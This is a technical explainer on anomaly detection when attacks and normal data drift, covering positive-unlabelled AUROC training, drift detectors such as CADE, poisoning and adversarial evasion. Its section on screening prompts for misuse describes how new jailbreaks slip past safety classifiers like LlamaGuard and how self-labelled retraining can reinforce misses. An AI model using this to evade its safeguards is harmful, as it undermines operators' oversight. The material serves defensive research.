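The last M is always 1/2, because each pair of normal items appears in both orders and the two values of σ add up to 1. So as long as π_use isn't zero, a detector that raises M(new log, normal) also raises the AUROC for the new anomalies, and the developer doesn't need to know π_use.

There is no clean normal set either, so the method subtracts the known anomalies from the old log. The loss to minimise is

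− M(new log, old log) + π_train · M(new log, known anomalies)

The first term trains the detector to score items in the new log higher than items in the old one. The second corrects for the known anomalies in the old log by training the detector to score them above items in the new log.

There is a simpler way to see why the ranking works. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) recalls a classical result that the best test for new items compares their density with the density of normal items. For any x,

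p_use(x) / p(x | normal) = π_use · p_use(x | anomalous) / p(x | normal) + (1 − π_use)

The right-hand side increases with the ratio of anomalous to normal density, so ranking items by the left-hand side gives the same order as ranking them by that ratio. In the network example, the left-hand ratio is 2.5 for uploads, 0.92 for browsing and 0.90 for bursts.

Bursts come last because none of the new attacks are bursts. If the old burst attacks return, a detector with this ranking will miss them. A security team should therefore keep its old detector running too, or use a method that retains the known anomalies.

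### Results with 10% to 30% new anomalies

Kumagai and colleagues tested their loss with only 10 labelled anomalies and 5,000 items in each unlabelled set. Anomalies made up 10% of the old set and 10%, 20% or 30% of the new set. Depending on the test, the normal items were even digits (handwritten or from photographed house numbers), upper-body garments or animals. The new set always contained the known kinds of anomaly and several new ones.

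The table gives average AUROC over eight runs. The method without adaptation also maximises AUROC, but uses only the old data. Unlike the AUROC loss, the recursive estimator was given the true share of anomalies in the new data.

| Data | New share | No adaptation | Recursive estimator | AUROC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 0.801 | 0.815 | 0.723 |
| | 20% | 0.801 | 0.871 | 0.854 |
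| | 30% | 0.800 | 0.914 | 0.902 |
| Clothing | 10% | 0.937 | 0.920 | 0.787 |
| | 20% | 0.937 | 0.929 | 0.891 |
| | 30% | 0.938 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| House numbers | 10% | 0.518 | 0.511 | 0.554 |
| | 20% | 0.518 | 0.522 | 0.660 |
| | 30% | 0.518 | 0.519 | 0.736 |
| Animals and vehicles | 10% | 0.749 | 0.434 | 0.727 |
| | 20% | 0.741 | 0.536 | 0.825 |
| | 30% | 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.874 |

With 30% anomalies in the new data, the AUROC loss beat the method without adaptation on every data set, by a wide margin on three of them. With 10%, it did worse on three of the four. On clothing, adapting lowered AUROC from 0.937 to 0.787.

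Kumagai and colleagues count their method as the best, or not significantly different from the best, in 11 of the 12 settings. That count is generous, because eight runs can easily miss a real difference when results vary as much as they did for handwritten digits at 10%, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.094.

The method also did better when the old data contained fewer anomalies. Reducing their share from 10% to 1% raised its AUROC with 10% new anomalies from 0.723 to 0.871 on handwritten digits and from 0.787 to 0.969 on clothing. This is an advantage in applications where the old log is nearly clean.

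The method doesn't need the new share, but knowing it often helps. The new share sets a lower bound on the true loss, and the training loss sometimes fell below that bound, which is a sign of overfitting. When the researchers penalised training losses below the bound, average AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.885 on handwritten digits and from 0.879 to 0.954 on clothing, but fell from 0.650 to 0.572 on house numbers.

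They also tried the method on tables of medical data. It scored 0.747 for predicting which hospital patients would be readmitted, compared with 0.695 for the recursive estimator and at most 0.562 for the others. For diagnosing high blood pressure, it scored 0.630 and the recursive estimator scored 0.643.

### Rare anomalies

Even 10% is far above the rate in many applications, such as the earlier network example, where attacks make up 0.01% of events. Such rarity is a problem because M(new log, normal) then changes little as the detector improves. According to its formula, going from chance to a perfect ranking raises it from 0.5 to 0.55 if 10% of the new items are anomalies, but only to 0.505 if 1% are.

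Random variation can easily hide such a small rise. For two samples of 5,000 items from the same distribution, AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.006. At 1% anomalies, the difference in AUROC between a useless detector and a perfect one is smaller than one standard deviation.

At 0.01%, the whole range is 0.00005. Each log would need about 67 million events to reduce the noise to that level, which is more than two months of traffic at a million events a day. Methods that look for small clusters might need far fewer events, because 100 nearly identical flows of a kind absent from the old log would stand out immediately.

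In *Positive-unlabeled AUC Maximization under Covariate Shift*, Kumagai and colleagues retested their 2024 method with rarer anomalies. In one experiment, the kinds of anomaly stayed the same, and anomalies made up 1% of the old data. The table gives AUROC on handwritten digits.

| Anomalies in the new data | 2024 method | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.562 | 0.938 |
| 5% | 0.762 | 0.930 |
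| 10% | 0.866 | 0.932 |

At 1%, the 2024 method fell almost to chance even though Kumagai and colleagues had changed nothing between the old and new data. They attribute this to the method's reliance on extracting anomalies from the new unlabelled data. The experiment contained no new kinds of anomaly, so it favours methods that don't adapt, but it shows how much adaptation can harm detection when anomalies are rare.

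A team might reduce the problem by applying the method only to traffic that another rule has already marked as suspicious, where attacks are more common. The normal traffic that this rule marks would have to be of the same kind before and after the drift.

### Where the shares come from

All of these methods require the share of anomalies in the old log, which can't be estimated from unlabelled data without further assumptions. In the network example, 80% of known attacks are bursts, and the old log contains 1,250 bursts. Any share of attacks from 0% to 15.6% fits these data. At 0%, all the bursts are normal traffic and make up 12.5% of it. At 15.6%, the log contains 1,562 attacks and every burst is malicious.

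*Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data through the lens of* (2025) states that the distribution of normal items can be computed from the data if the share of anomalies is known, and that estimating an unknown share requires specific assumptions. A common assumption is that some kinds of item are always anomalies. The estimate is then the largest share that fits the data. Here it would be 15.6% rather than the true 10%, because some normal flows are also bursts.

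Moderate errors may not matter much. In their 2024 experiments, Kumagai and colleagues estimated the old share at between 7.7% and 14.6%, when the true share was 10%. Using these estimates raised AUROC from 0.826 to 0.845 on handwritten digits and lowered it from 0.879 to 0.857 on clothing. The other two results hardly changed.

The way a team collects its labels can introduce a less obvious error. If it labels some attacks in a log and removes them, the rest of the log contains a smaller share of attacks. According to *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025), the share that remains is

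(1 − c) · π / (1 − c · π)

where c is the fraction of anomalies that the team has labelled. If attacks were 10% of the log and the team removed half of them, they now make up 5.3%. The same benchmark found that many algorithms get worse when their developers overlook this difference.

Setting an alarm threshold also requires knowing the share of anomalies in the new log, even for a detector trained with the AUROC loss. If 10% of 5,000 new items are anomalies, the threshold should be just below the 500th-highest score. Kumagai and colleagues suggest estimating this share by extracting normal items from the old log with positive-unlabelled learning, then applying a standard estimation method to those items and the new log. Analysts who work down the list from the highest score don't need a threshold.

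### When the normal class changes too

In the network example, the team concluded that 800 extra uploads were attacks, but a new backup system could produce the same logs. The methods treat every change in the unlabelled data as a change in the anomalies, so they would train the detector to flag the backups.

Adaptation can make a detector worse, as the covariate-shift experiments of Kumagai and colleagues show. In the old data, 90% of the digits were 0, 1, 2 or 3. In the new data, 90% were 4 or above, so the mix of even digits, which were the normal class, changed along with the mix of odd ones. With 1% anomalies, the 2024 method had an AUROC of 0.402 on handwritten digits and 0.236 on house numbers, while a method that used only the old data scored 0.795 and 0.548. The adapted detector did worse than chance, probably in part because it treated the newly common normal digits as anomalies.

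In a more realistic test, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained spam classifiers on email from 2005 and tested them on email from 2007, half of which was spam. Their best method had an error rate of 25.1%, compared with 40.9% for ordinary positive-unlabelled learning and 35.2% for the covariate-shift method. A classifier given labels for the 2007 email had an error rate of 0.6%.

The legitimate messages had also changed, from largely emails from the energy company Enron in 2005 to mostly emails from a university server in 2007. Hammoudeh and Lowd take the result as evidence that their methods still help when the normal class shifts somewhat. But an error rate of 25.1% is too high for a spam filter, and the features can separate the two classes almost perfectly, as the 0.6% error rate shows. On newsgroup messages, with the same kind of text features and a stable normal class, their methods came within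 a few percentage points of the classifier with new labels. The change in legitimate mail therefore probably explains much of the gap between 25.1% and 0.6%, although the test doesn't isolate its effect.

The reverse problem, where the anomalies stay the same and only the normal class changes, is much easier. The old labels are still correct, so a developer can apply ordinary positive-unlabelled learning to the new data. If both classes change arbitrarily, Hammoudeh and Lowd note that learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions.

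*When Normality Shifts* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption. Its detector keeps training on unlabelled test data so that it stops flagging normal items that have changed. In the network example, this could help if the extra uploads were backups, but if they were attacks, the detector might learn to accept them. Asking the IT department about a new backup system might show which they were.

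### Methods that use extra information

Several newer methods relax the assumption of a fixed normal class, but they require some other information about the new data. *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes no assumption about which class has changed but requires a few labelled anomalies from after the drift. The method can therefore be used before a large labelled set is available, but only once those first anomalies have been labelled.

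Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, use two unlabelled sets from each period instead of labelled data. The two sets must contain different, known shares of anomalies. One set could be the flows that an unreliable filter flagged and the other the flows it passed, if the team knows how often the filter is wrong. Because the sets mix normal and anomalous data in different proportions, subtracting one from the other in the right amounts recovers both classes.

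The researchers used 5,000 old items and between 100 and 300 new ones. On photographs of kinds missing from the old data, combining both sets with adjusted weights gave an accuracy of 0.829, compared with 0.693 for training on the new items alone and 0.826 for the old ones alone. Combining them without adjusting the weights gave 0.828, so the adjustment added almost nothing there. On handwritten digits, when the link between images and labels had changed, adjusting the weights raised accuracy from 0.692 to 0.721, but training on the new items alone reached 0.733.

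*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Augmented Classes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the normal class fixed and extends the subtraction to three outputs: known anomaly, normal and new class. In the network example, the detector would report whether a flow resembled an old burst attack or one of the new uploads. Analysts could then deal with familiar attacks as usual and investigate the new ones first. The method assumes that known attacks still look the same, so it handles new kinds of anomaly better than old kinds that have changed.

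A list of known attacks can also be unrepresentative even without drift, because blocklists mostly contain widely known types. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, correct for this with a confidence score for each labelled anomaly, such as the share of analysts who judged it malicious. Their method gives more weight to an anomaly that is almost certainly malicious but of a kind that rarely gets a label. It requires every kind of anomaly to have some chance of being on the list, so it does not cover attacks that first appear after the team has compiled the list.

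## Noticing drift and retraining the detector

An analyst can often tell a new attack from a new backup system, which no method can do from unlabelled logs alone. A security team can therefore adapt its detector in a cycle. A drift detector picks out incoming items that look unlike the training data, analysts label some of them, and developers retrain the main detector with the new labels. The labels still arrive late, but the analysts spend their time on the items most likely to be new.

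The selection matters because people can label so few items. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, estimate that analysts would need eight hours to label 0.01% of a stream of a million web items a day. That is 100 items, at about five minutes each.

The main detector's confidence is a poor guide to drift, because a classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the classes it knows, even when an item belongs to none of them.

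### Distance from every known class

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, instead measure how far an item lies from each class in the training data. Their system, CADE, uses a contrastive autoencoder. Besides learning to rebuild each item x from its code, as x̂, the network trains on pairs of labelled items, so that items of the same class get similar codes and items of different classes get distant ones. If d is the distance between the two codes in a pair, the loss is

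average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · average of [ (1 − y) · d² + y · max(0, m − d)² ]

where y is 0 for a pair from the same class and 1 for a pair from different classes. Same-class pairs add more to the loss the further apart they are. Pairs from different classes add to it only while they are closer than m. If m is 10, such a pair adds 36 at a distance of 4 and nothing at a distance of 10 or more.

CADE then averages the codes in each class to find its centre, and records how far the training items lie from it. Some classes are more spread out than others, so the score of a new item at distance dᵢ from the centre of class i is

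Aᵢ = | dᵢ − median distance in class i | / MADᵢ

MADᵢ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much the training items' distances vary around their median. CADE flags an item if its score exceeds 3.5 for every class. Suppose the median distance in a class is 2 and a new item lies at distance 6. If MADᵢ is 0.5, the item scores 8 for that class. If MADᵢ is 2, it scores only 2, and CADE accepts it as a member of the class.

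Analysts start with the flagged item that is furthest from its nearest centre. They can't tell from a high score alone what is unusual about an item, so CADE also looks for a small set of features that explain the distance. It replaces them with values from a typical member of the nearest class and checks how much closer the item moves. CADE had not trained on an Android malware family called FakeDoc. For one FakeDoc program, many of the chosen features concerned reading and sending text messages, which fits the family because it signs its victims up to paid text services.

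These explanations worked less well for network traffic. Replacing the chosen features brought 98% of FakeDoc programs inside the boundary of a known class, but only 1.4% of flows from an infiltration attack.

### What happens as classes are withheld

Researchers test a drift detector by removing some classes from the training data and counting how many of the flagged items belong to them. Yang and colleagues tested CADE by withholding one class at a time from a collection of Android malware and from a set of network traffic. They also trained it on the largest 5, 10 or 15 families in a security company's Windows malware and tested it on files from the following month.

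Kuppa and Le-Khac compared CADE with their own method, which also uses a contrastive autoencoder. They added a second, geometric measure of distance to the usual straight-line one, hoping to make the detector harder to manipulate. Their method collects flagged items until they have moved far enough from the known classes to form a new class, then retrains the network.

| Test | Unseen classes | F1, CADE | F1, Kuppa and Le-Khac |
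|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, 7 known families | 1 | 0.96 | – |
| Network traffic, normal and 2 known attacks | 1 | 0.96 | – |
| Windows malware, 5 known families | 165 | 0.97 | – |
| Windows malware, 10 known families | 160 | 0.95 | – |
| Windows malware, 15 known families | 155 | 0.87 | – |
| Network traffic, Kuppa and Le-Khac's tests | 2 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Network traffic, Kuppa and Le-Khac's tests | 4 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

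On Windows malware, CADE detected 98% of the files from unseen families when it was trained on five families, but 80% when it was trained on 15. With 15, it still detected at least some files from 140 of the 155 unseen families. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the training families, some of whose new versions were further from the old ones than the unseen families were.

The Windows and Android tests contained only malware. They show that CADE can pick out a new family among old ones, which is easier than finding it among ordinary software that is also changing.

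In Kuppa and Le-Khac's tests, withholding four classes instead of two lowered F1 for every method. But F1 depends on the threshold and on how many items are new. On the same network data, their own method's AUROC fell only from 0.898 to 0.885, so it still ranked the items almost as well despite its lower F1. On web addresses, where some categories overlap, its AUROC fell more, from 0.928 to 0.846.

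Yang and colleagues also tested CADE as a way to choose apps for retraining. They trained a malware classifier on one collection of Android apps and tried it on a slightly newer one, where its F1 was 0.70. After they added correct labels for the 100 apps that CADE ranked as most unusual and retrained the classifier, F1 rose to 0.91. With 250 labels it reached 0.94. Apps chosen by an earlier drift detector, Transcend, raised F1 to no more than 0.76. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen apps, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from CADE's selection and how much from having any recent labels.

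### Hiding part of the detector

CADE leaves attacks on the drift detector to later work. Sethi and Kantardzic take such attacks as their starting point. They hide some of the detector's checks to stop attackers from imitating normal data so closely that retraining can't help.

Suppose normal items have the features (1, 1) and malicious ones have (0, 0). If the detector requires both features to be 1, only attacks that exactly copy normal items pass, and nobody can find them in the data afterwards. If it checks only the first feature, attackers can pass more easily, but they cannot learn by testing the detector that the second feature matters. Many of their attacks will be (1, 0), which a second, hidden model can recognise.

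Sethi and Kantardzic rank the features by how informative they are and deal them out to two models. The visible model makes all the decisions. The hidden model classifies the same items, but its answers never leave the system. A running average tracks how often the two disagree:

rₜ = λ · rₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · Dₜ

Dₜ is 1 if the two models classify item t differently and 0 if they classify it the same way. When the average of Dₜ moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, the system requests labels. It retrains both models only if the labels confirm that accuracy has fallen.

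The researchers tested this on four data sets with simulated attackers who avoided the region where the visible model was uncertain. An ordinary alarm, which counts the items in that region, did not sound during any wave of attacks. Accuracy over the whole stream was 69% to 74%, the same as with no alarm. The hidden-model alarm sounded on every data set, and retraining raised accuracy to between 85% and 97%, using labels for at most 5% of the items. A system with labels for every item reached 94% to 98%.

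Disagreement between the models also helped to choose which items to label. In a test where only 5% of items were attacks and analysts could label 5% of the items collected after the alarm, random selection produced a training set with 4% attacks and led to an F1 of 0.66. Prioritising items on which the models disagreed raised these figures to 48% and 0.84.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The normal class never changed, and in the main tests half of all items were malicious. In the earlier network example, only 100 of 1,000,000 daily events are attacks. If the two models disagree on 2% of normal events, they produce about 20,000 disagreements a day, give or take about 140 by chance. Even if every attack caused a disagreement, the extra 100 would not stand out. An alarm based on averages can reveal a large wave of attacks, but detecting rare ones requires a method like CADE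 that judges each item separately.

The features must also be redundant enough for each half to support an accurate model. After an attack, the developers have to decide whether to divide the features between the models again. Doing so usually improved accuracy in the tests, but it moves some hidden features into the visible model, where attackers can learn about them.

### Drift that an alarm can't detect

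Like the detector it monitors, a drift detector has to recognise classes that were not in its training data. CADE accepts a region around each known class, so it does not flag a new attack that falls inside one. Its contrastive loss also trains the network to separate the known classes, so a feature that doesn't distinguish them may have little influence on the codes, even if it is the only sign of the next attack.

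Alarms that monitor a whole stream have a further weakness, which Hinder and colleagues describe exactly. Most of these alarms compare the data in two windows of time, such as this week and last week. Consider any kind of item, and let its share of the data vary over time. Hinder and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data and a perfect measure of difference, the alarm misses the drift if and only if

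average share in window 1 = average share in window 2

for every kind of item and every pair of windows that the alarm compares. For common choices of windows, they work out which changes satisfy this condition:

| Windows that the alarm compares | Changes that it never detects |
|---|---|
| Two neighbouring windows of equal length that both move forward | Any pattern that repeats with exactly that length |
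| A fixed early window and a moving one | A pattern that repeats with the length of the moving window and has the same average as the early data |
| All earlier data and a moving window | Any change within the initial period, followed by a constant mix equal to that period's average |

Suppose a mail server receives a burst of spam every Monday. If the bursts were already there when monitoring began, an alarm that compares neighbouring weeks never sounds, because any seven days in a row contain one Monday. If the bursts start later, the first week with a burst differs from the week before.

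A second alarm with different windows removes many of these gaps, because a drift stays hidden only if both alarms miss it. If one alarm uses seven-day windows and the other uses five-day windows, the only repeating patterns that escape both are those that repeat every day. In simulations with 500 runs for each combination of drift and windows, the theory's predictions of which drifts would escape were correct in all but one case.

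Engineers can also use such a gap deliberately. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where pressure changes with daily and weekly demand. Their alarm reacted to weekends when they used one-day windows, but with one-week windows it no longer reacted to the weekly cycle and mainly detected the leak.

### Attacks on a classifier and a drift detector together

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examined a malware classifier paired with a drift detector, either CADE or Transcendent (a newer version of Transcend). In most of their tests, analysts inspected the 500 files that the drift detector ranked as most unusual. In those tests, an attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the file benign and the drift detector did not rank it among those 500.

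Changes that fool the classifier don't always get past CADE. As the researchers altered malware more heavily, it eventually got past the combined system less often, because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. More moderate changes worked better, so CADE made the attack harder but didn't prevent it.

Transcendent behaved differently because it compares a new file with the training files of the predicted class, in this study by their distance from the boundary between malware and harmless software. Unlike CADE, which draws a closed region around each class, this version of Transcendent set no outer limit on the harmless side, so a file far over on that side counted as typical even if it looked like no real program.

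Retraining alone does little against deliberate evasion. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed malware classifiers over three years and found that regular retraining on selected, labelled samples did the most to maintain ordinary performance. But simulated attackers who knew the classifier still evaded it 98% of the time, and those who didn't know it succeeded 89% of the time. Training on examples of these attacks cut their success rate to almost zero but gave little protection against ordinary drift. With both kinds of training, attackers succeeded about 20% of the time.

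### Learning from data that attackers supply

Retraining gives attackers another opportunity, because some of the new training data may come from them. Planting data to influence a model is called poisoning.

Suppose a detector flags any upload that is more than 20% larger than the largest one it accepted the week before. The largest normal upload is 100 megabytes, so the limit starts at 120 megabytes. If someone sends one harmless upload just under the limit every week, the detector accepts it, retrains and raises the limit by almost 20%. After ten weeks, the limit is about 740 megabytes, and the detector will accept an upload of stolen data that it would have flagged at the start.

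A less sensitive rule reduces the damage. Suppose the detector instead accepts uploads up to 20 megabytes above last week's average, and normal uploads average 50. If a tenth of all uploads are planted ones at the limit, the average rises to 52 in the first week but then stays below 52.3, because the other nine tenths are normal. The limit starts at 70 and never exceeds 72.3.

Kuppa and Le-Khac describe the same danger in industrial control systems, where an intruder who controls some of the sensors could change their readings so slowly that the system records them as normal. They tested their method by corrupting 5% to 25% of selected data. They report that its accuracy remained stable with up to 20% corrupted, while that of the other drift detectors fell steeply. But their simulated attackers did not know which defences the system used, so the test doesn't show how well the method would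 work against an attacker who had studied its distance measure.

Correct labels don't remove the danger, because the planted items can be harmless. Yang, Lie and Papernot point out that security companies collect recent files from public platforms where anyone can upload them, and that analysts can't examine each one closely. In their experiments, the planted files were harmless and correctly labelled, but they shared a hidden pattern that the attackers could later add to malware.

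Planting more of these files sometimes made the attack on CADE less successful. The autoencoder has to give the files different codes to rebuild them accurately. When many planted files had to fit into the small space near the centre of the harmless class, the network moved some of them further out, where CADE was more likely to flag them. This is a side effect of the design and isn't a reliable defence.

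### Classifiers that screen prompts for misuse

Companies that offer language models often use a separate classifier to screen prompts for misuse. Ordinary requests are the normal class, and the anomalous class includes jailbreaks, which are prompts intended to make a model ignore its safety rules. New kinds of jailbreak appear all the time. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of three disguised kinds that were not in its training data.

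In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this drift over ten months, from February to December 2023, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts. They trained a classifier on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

They then retrained it every week on all the data collected so far. In one version, people labelled every new prompt. In another, the classifier labelled them itself, and the researchers treated its labels as correct. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at two fixed false alarm rates.

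| Training | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with the classifier's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The classifier's own labels worked as well as human ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's classifier recognised nearly all of the next week's jailbreaks, so its labels were almost always right. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the classifier retrained on its own labels missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed without retraining.

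The data also favoured gradual adaptation. The researchers sampled about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from only 76 published prompts, according to how popular each prompt was at the time. Much of the drift therefore came from changes in popularity, and a classifier that had learned a prompt could recognise it again later. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier.

The researchers automatically generated two entirely new kinds of jailbreak. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, the retrained classifier caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. If such prompts began to arrive in real traffic, self-labelling would put most of them into the next training set as ordinary requests. Retraining would then reinforce the classifier's mistakes, even if no attacker had planned it.

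Piet and colleagues therefore added a monitor that tests whether a suspicious prompt reliably makes a model give harmful answers. It caught 51% and 79% of the same two kinds. On the main data, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, far more than the retrained classifier did. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new jailbreaks for analysts.

Newer work suggests that ordinary tests overstate how well detectors handle unfamiliar data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets. For one model, AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same data sets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each data set from training in turn. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

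The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from, which is a form of shortcut learning. However, some of the withheld data sets contained only ordinary prompts, so the drop reflects normality shift as well as adversarial drift.

Developers have begun to build the whole cycle of noticing drift and retraining into working products. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that monitors a deployed classifier's traffic for new forms of jailbreak and new categories of harm. Each confirmed discovery starts a round of updating, and the classifier went through six rounds, but no update can begin until a person or a system has noticed the new kind.

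Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, try to speed up that first step. They compare each prompt in a stream of jailbreaks with stored examples from every known source, meaning a known attack method used on a particular model. For source k with n stored examples, they calculate

pₖ = (1 + number of stored examples at least as unusual as the new prompt) / (n + 1)

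A small pₖ is evidence that the prompt did not come from source k. The method averages −log pₖ over the last ten prompts and takes the lowest average among the known sources. Prompts from a known source usually average about 1 for that source, while ten prompts with a pₖ of 0.02 average 3.9. The alarm sounds if the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. A switch from one known source to another can set off the alarm briefly, but the old source's prompts stop affecting the result after 12 new prompts.

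This alarm detected 46% of unseen sources. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%, but evidence from before a switch can still affect it. When Qian and colleagues added either alarm to an existing classifier and sent all later prompts in the stream for stricter review, the system stopped an additional 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. Their method assumes a stream of jailbreaks, but a real service would first have to find them among its ordinary traffic.

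## How drift combines with small adversarial perturbations

An attacker can get past a detector by inventing a new kind of anomaly, by altering an existing anomaly slightly until its score looks normal, or by doing both. Researchers often test only one of these at a time, so a detector that does well in tests on new kinds may still miss a familiar kind that has been altered slightly.

### Two separate tests

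Write A(x) for a detector's anomaly score and T for its threshold. The attacker may add a change δ of size at most ε. If the anomalies in use follow the distribution Q, the detection rate under attack is

P( A(x + δ) > T for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ), for x drawn from Q

Drift changes the test distribution Q, while perturbation adds a small change δ, of size at most ε, to each input. In a test on unaltered images of jeeps, a class new to Q, only Q changes and ε is zero, whereas in a test on altered images of birds, a class already in Q, Q stays the same and ε is positive.

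The table uses the earlier one-feature example, with normal data centred on 0, and assumes an attacker can shift any item by up to 0.5. Each cell gives the share of items flagged, first without the shift and then with it.

| Items | Two-class rule: flag anything above 2 | Closed rule: flag anything more than 2.28 from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Known anomalies, centred on 4 | 97.7% → 93.3% | 95.7% → 88.9% |
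| New anomalies, centred on −4 | 0% → 0% | 95.7% → 88.9% |
| New anomalies, centred on 1 | 15.9% → 6.7% | 10.1% → 3.8% |
| Normal items (false alarms) | 2.3% → 6.7% | 2.3% → 7.5% |

On the known kind of anomaly, the two-class rule loses about four percentage points under the shift, and the closed rule loses about seven. Closing the region helps with drift here, but not with perturbation.

The shift does little damage here because there is only one feature to change, whereas a photograph has many thousands. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every pixel by 4/255 of the brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1.57. Random noise of the same strength typically moves it by only 0.016, because most of the changes cancel out.

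### Pushing anomalies in and normal items out

An attacker can aim for many different mistakes in a classifier with many classes, but only two in a one-class detector: accepting an anomaly as normal, or flagging a normal item as anomalous. Lau and colleagues point out that an attack on an anomaly has a definite target, the normal class, while an attack on a normal item only has to make it look less normal.

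Most of the attacks in this research use projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an item in many small steps. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, write one step as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + y · α · sign(∇A(xₜ))

Here y is +1 for a normal item and −1 for an anomaly, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇A gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the score. The attack therefore raises the scores of normal items and lowers those of anomalies. If the total change exceeds ε, the method reduces it to within that limit.

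An intruder wants the attack that hides malicious traffic. A saboteur might prefer the one that causes false alarms, since many false alarms can persuade a security team to switch the detector off. The drone detector is unusual because its normal class is drones, which are also what the police are looking for. Someone who wants to hide a drone has to move it out of the normal class, and can do so in any direction.

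Researchers often report the AUROC after attacking both normal and anomalous inputs. It can then fall far below 0.5, because the attack can reverse the ranking rather than just randomise it. This measure is pessimistic for a network monitor, since an intruder can alter their own traffic but usually not everyone else's.

### Features that help but break easily

The best-known explanation of why small perturbations work comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let the label y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

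E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls the left-hand side of the second condition the feature's robust usefulness.

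Suppose one feature of a drone detector responds to the outline of rotors and has a usefulness of 0.9. If a faint perturbation can lower its usefulness by at most 0.1, its robust usefulness is 0.8. Another feature responds to a fine texture that drone photographs tend to have. Its usefulness is 0.3, but the same perturbation can lower it by up to 0.8. Its robust usefulness is therefore −0.5, which means that under attack the texture points to the wrong class.

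As in shortcut learning, ordinary training rewards a model for using the texture as well as the rotors. Ilyas and colleagues argue that reliance on such features is a major source of adversarial vulnerability. Two models trained separately on similar data are likely to learn similar textures, which would explain why a perturbation computed for one often works on the other. An attacker may therefore not need access to the detector itself.

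### Drones, jeeps and blurry trucks

Lau and colleagues tested drift and perturbation on the same detectors. They wanted models small enough for a device with little computing power, so they used three image encoders: MobileNetV3-small (3 million parameters), EfficientNetB0 (5.3 million) and ResNet18 (11 million). All three were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, which used the bump activation from equality separation.

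The training set contained 328 pictures of drones, 110 of birds, 109 of bald eagles and 109 of airliners. The test set had 100 other drones, more pictures of the three seen anomaly classes, and seven further classes chosen to represent two kinds of drift:

| | Similar imagery (ImageNet photographs) | Different imagery (low-resolution CIFAR-10 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject (things that fly) | Vultures, airships | Aeroplanes, birds |
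| Different subject (things on the ground) | Cranes (the machines), jeeps | Trucks |

Moving down the grid changes what the picture shows, which the researchers call semantic drift, while moving right changes how it looks. The low-resolution aeroplanes and birds test whether the detector recognises a known kind of anomaly in a different form, since it trained on airliners and birds.

Without an attack, all three detectors were well above chance on every class. On the seen birds, average precision was 0.966 for EfficientNetB0 and 0.975 for ResNet18, where chance is 0.256. Scores for unseen classes were generally lower and varied more between the three runs, with the largest drop on cranes and jeeps. MobileNetV3, the smallest encoder, got worse with both kinds of drift, while the other two were less affected by the low-resolution pictures.

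Lau and colleagues suggest that the detectors may not have learned very well what makes something a drone. That is plausible, because all the training anomalies were flying objects, so the detectors never had to reject a vehicle on the ground. The better results on low-resolution pictures may be due to the blur, which sets these pictures apart from the training photographs of drones. A detector could therefore reject a blurred truck without recognising that it is a truck.

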